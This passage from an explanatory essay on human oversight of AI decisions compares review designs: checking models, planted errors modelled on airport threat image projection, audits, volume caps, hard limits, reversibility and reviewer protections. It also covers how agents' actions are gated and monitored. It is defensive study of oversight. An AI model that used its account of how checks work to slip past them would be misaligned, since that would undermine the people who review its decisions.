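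But the reviewer then depends on four models instead of one. Suppose each of the three checking models flags 80% of the first model's errors. If they miss errors independently, fewer than 1% go unflagged. If they all miss the same errors, 20% do. Now suppose Dana catches 90% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the others, because she has learned to relax when she sees no flag. She catches 89% of all errors in the first case and 74% in the second. Most of the errors she misses in the second case are ones that no model flagged, and those are the errors a human reviewer is most needed to catch. This is a realistic worry, because the British mammography readers found fewer of the cancers that had no AI prompt.

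Checking models also raise false flags. If each one wrongly flags 5% of sound proposals, again independently, about 14% of sound proposals get at least one flag. Among Dana's 1,000 weekly claims, roughly 138 would be flagged wrongly and at most 30 correctly. She would soon be in the same position as the doctors who override drug alerts. The insurer could require two flags before alerting her, but would then miss more errors.

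Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend showing the exact passages behind a conclusion, the date of each source and any sources that conflict. This can backfire through what they call "legitimacy laundering", where a retrieved document makes a conclusion look well supported even when the cited passage doesn't justify it, so a link to the source helps only if somebody opens it.

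### Planted errors and audits of approvals

The problem of rare errors is extreme in airport security, where a screener may never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of about 1% to 4% of real bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, she checks the bag again without the added image.

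Projecting fake threats into baggage X-rays lets an airport measure each screener's catch rate. It also gives screeners more targets to find, and feedback they would hardly ever get from real threats. Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum need extra training. They can return to screening only after passing a test, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

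In 2025, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked whether the scores mean anything. They had about 1.2 million planted images from 728 screeners at a European airport, along with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The scores predicted the covert results. (An earlier study that they cite found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another.)

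Screeners' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 planted images each, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was noise. Buser and colleagues say that a score with consequences for an individual should reach at least 0.8. By the formula they use, that would take about 170 images, and 0.9 would take nearly 390. The screeners in the data saw an average of about 410 a year, so an airport can test this much, but few offices could.

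Dana's employer needs far fewer planted errors if it only wants to tell a poor reviewer from a good one, for example by setting a pass mark to separate a reviewer who catches 50% of errors from one who catches 80%.

| Planted errors | Pass mark | Chance that a 50% reviewer passes | Chance that an 80% reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 88% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 91% |
| 30 | 20 | 5% | 97% |

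A fair test needs at least about 20 planted errors. At one per 100 claims, Dana would see that many in two weeks. To tell a reviewer who catches 70% of planted errors from one who catches 80%, the insurer would need about 120, even if it accepted failing one good reviewer in five. To check whether a new screen design had raised the catch rate from 50% to 80%, it would need about 40 before the change and 40 after.

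Planted errors can also give people a reason to check. If the reviewer expects a check to save her $0.80 but cost her $2 in effort, she needs another $1.20 to make it worthwhile. If her employer plants errors in 2% of cases and she finds 80% of them, a $75 bonus for each one she finds adds that $1.20 per check on average. The employer pays the $1.20 and avoids an average loss of $8. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. But a bonus for catches alone would also encourage the reviewer to reject everything, so the employer has to count false rejections too. The usual airport system does not measure false alarms, although a version that inserts images of whole bags can.

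The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. When 51 screeners rated 600 planted images for Riz à Porta and colleagues, they judged that 34% of them had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. A screener could learn to spot the fakes instead of the threats. An insurer might find it easier to fake a wrong claim decision than a gun, but it can plant only the mistakes it has thought of, so Dana could catch a much larger share of the planted mistakes than of the ones the insurer hasn't thought of.

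Audits of approvals can find kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant. In an audit, a second person decides a sample of approved cases again without knowing the first result. Audits find errors slowly when errors are rare. If Dana catches 15 of the 30 errors in a week, about 1.5% of her approvals are wrong, and an auditor who rechecks 100 of them will find one or two errors on average. Planted errors are therefore a better way to measure a reviewer.

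When a reviewer misses planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the employer respond with a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the data to rate its staff. Reviewers who expect to be rated this way have a reason to look for planted errors rather than real ones.

The same method works on the AI, and it needs few test cases. In the heart-sound trial, most participants never noticed that the AI's accuracy had dropped from 90% to 60%. Suppose a hospital gave the AI ten recordings with known diagnoses and investigated whenever it got seven or fewer right. The hospital would detect that drop 83% of the time without relying on doctors to notice it, with a 7% chance of a false alarm while the AI was still 90% accurate.

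### A cap on volume

If an employer gives one person 2,000 cases in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can do 160 a day without taking a break, so even Dana's 200 claims a day would be 40 too many.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put people in roughly this position. Workshop participants had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or making sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. The workshops collected participants' opinions but didn't measure how many errors they caught, so they can't show which approach finds more.

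Checking all 2,000 cases properly would take 100 hours, or a day's work for 13 people. If 2% of the cases are wrong and the reviewers catch half of those, they find 20 errors, one for every five hours of work. Five hours may be reasonable for catching a wrongly refused operation but far too long for a mistake over a parking permit.

With only one reviewer, somebody has to choose which 160 cases she sees. A random 8% of the cases will contain about 8% of the errors. If software can pick a riskier 8% that contains 60% of the errors, she will catch 12 at the same catch rate, or one every 40 minutes. This is a much better use of her time, but it gives a lot of authority to whoever sets the selection rule, as in the Swedish breast screening trial. Reserving perhaps 20 of her 160 cases for random selection would show whether the software is missing something.

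Kasneci and Kasneci propose minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions, which would turn this arithmetic into a rule. A cap addresses the lack of time and probably some of the fatigue. It makes careful review possible but doesn't guarantee it, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands even early in a session.

### Deciding on plans, limits and rules

When there are too many decisions for anyone to check, people can decide in advance what an agent should try to do, how much it may spend and which steps it may never take. Pre-trade limits and kill switches work this way in trading. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one report in real time, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many scans and retrains the software, and a compliance officer can use patient reports to demand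 retraining.

A committee that spends 40 hours on a rule covering 50,000 claims a year gives the rule its full attention while spending less than three seconds per claim. The committee can also look at results for a whole town or age group, which Dana can't see from one file. But a mistake in the rule affects every case it covers, and an unusual case gets no individual thought unless the rule sends it to a person.

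Kasneci and Kasneci suggest grading an agent's actions by risk. Low-risk actions run automatically, medium-risk ones need confirmation from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk ones need independent verification. They would also prevent the model from authorizing its own actions. The model may propose a payment, but a separate program with fixed rules determines whether it can go through, however persuasive the model's explanation is. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that a person can judge related actions side by side.

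Good evidence supports hard limits as a guard against very large errors, as Citigroup's trading accident showed. There is much less evidence that people check plans well, and the plan rejections in Claude Code don't resolve the question. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve this checking by asking people questions about an AI's plan before they judged the accompanying draft. The 214 participants worked on five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors.

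In a direct comparison, questions about the plan's hidden assumptions led to more accurate judgements than "what if" questions about changing a step, but neither kind did significantly better than no questions. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, found worse results with the assumption questions than with none. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, even though these led to less accurate judgements in the direct comparison. So an organisation can't rely on its staff to tell it which questions work.

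Delaying serious actions or making them reversible gives people a second chance to catch mistakes. Suppose a developer catches 20% of an agent's wrongful deletions when asked to approve them, and someone notices 70% of the rest within a week because the data is missing. Keeping deleted data recoverable for that week would cut the share of wrongful deletions that cause lasting loss from 80% to 24%. Mistakes have time to become visible without anyone having to read more carefully, so this is one of the few designs that help with errors that weren't on the approval screen.

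Letting a person reverse an AI's decision works only for actions that somebody can undo, which excludes a sent email or a completed trade. Delaying an action also has a downside for somebody. If Uber had to wait three days before blocking a driver, an honest driver would have time to explain the detour, but a dishonest one could commit fraud for three more days. A delay protects a claimant if it postpones a refusal but hurts her if it postpones a payment. The employer should therefore choose the default for each type of case rather than add a waiting period to everything.

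### The reviewer's position

Several causes of failure have little to do with screen design. A reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the machine. The Citigroup trader found the error on a separate risk screen, and an interview helped persuade the Amsterdam court that Uber had really reviewed the fourth driver's case. The insurer could give Dana the original invoices and the right to phone claimants. Calls take time, so it would also have to lower her quota for that right to be useful.

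She also needs protection when she overrules the software and turns out to be wrong. The EU's Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from punishing people for this kind of oversight. An employer could also remove the extra paperwork for rejections, or ask for a sentence of explanation whichever button she clicks. The malpractice experiments didn't test whether protection makes anyone overrule an AI more often or more accurately. Full protection might encourage careless rejections, which is another reason to measure both rates.

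Mitchell and colleagues want the person who oversees a system to gain nothing from its output being approved, so a claims manager with a target for closed cases would not qualify. They would also drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Dropping them is probably the most expensive item on their list, because somebody else then has to keep the claims moving.

Practice without the machine is meant to prevent skill loss, but the colonoscopy studies leave it unclear how common or lasting that loss is, and nobody seems to know how much practice is enough. Suppose Dana decides ten of her 200 daily claims unaided, and that she is right 90% of the time and the software 97%. The practice then produces about one extra wrong decision a day, unless somebody compares her answers with the software's before they take effect. With that comparison, the practice cases also serve as the independent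 sample that reveals a fault in the software.

Rotation and breaks are meant to reduce fatigue. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners moved between four positions, usually after about 20 minutes at the X-ray screen. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for people who supervise agents, including turns doing the same task without AI. Rotation requires the employer to train more people for each position. It should help if fatigue explains why Anthropic's testers caught fewer planted commands late in a session, but the airport study didn't compare results with and without rotation.

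All of this still leaves the reviewer working inside a system that somebody else designed, but consultation gives workers a say in the system itself. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), an OECD study, describes a laboratory experiment with workers in three German manufacturing firms. The workers used a simulated algorithmic management system, which was altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council (the body German employees elect to represent them) then discussed how the system should operate.

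These consultations could lead to agreement on a design that the participants believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. That is encouraging, and it fits the experience at Kongsberg, where a strong union helped machine operators keep control of their programs. But the participants were judging a simulation, and Milanez calls for research with more people, sectors and countries. German works councils also have a recognised role that workers in many other countries lack, and without it management can consult workers and still install the system it had already chosen.

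### How the designs compare

No single design addresses every cause of failure, so an employer will usually need several. For Dana, a reasonable start would be a lower quota, access to the invoices and a few planted errors. The planted errors would show whether the other two changes had helped.

| Design | Cause of failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The machine's answer influences the reviewer | Mixed: forcing designs helped in an early online experiment, but judging first gave no benefit in two trials with clinicians |
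| Cues that show where to look | Errors are hard to see or take too much effort to check | Promising: a clear gain in one trial with 72 physicians |
| Planted errors | Errors are rare and reviewers get no feedback | Good for measuring airport screeners, limited for improving the review of AI decisions |
| Audits of approvals | Nobody knows which approvals were wrong | Sound as a way to measure, but slow when errors are rare |
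| Cap on volume | Reviewers lack time and get tired | Arithmetic shows when review is impossible, but not how much a cap improves it |
| Hard limits | There are too many decisions to check | Good for very large errors, from real accidents |
| Approval of plans | There are too many decisions to check | Weak: questions about the plan brought no reliable gain |
| Delay and reversibility | Errors become visible only later | Plausible, with little direct testing |
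| Independent information | The error isn't on the screen | Individual cases, such as Citigroup's |
| Protection when overruling | Reviewers fear blame | Indirect: experiments on how people assign blame |
| Practice without the machine | Reviewers lose skill | Weak: the evidence on skill loss is itself mixed |
| Rotation and breaks | Reviewers get tired or bored | Established practice at an airport, but no comparison with AI review |
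| Consulting workers | The people who know the work have no say in the system | Early: one simulation in three firms |
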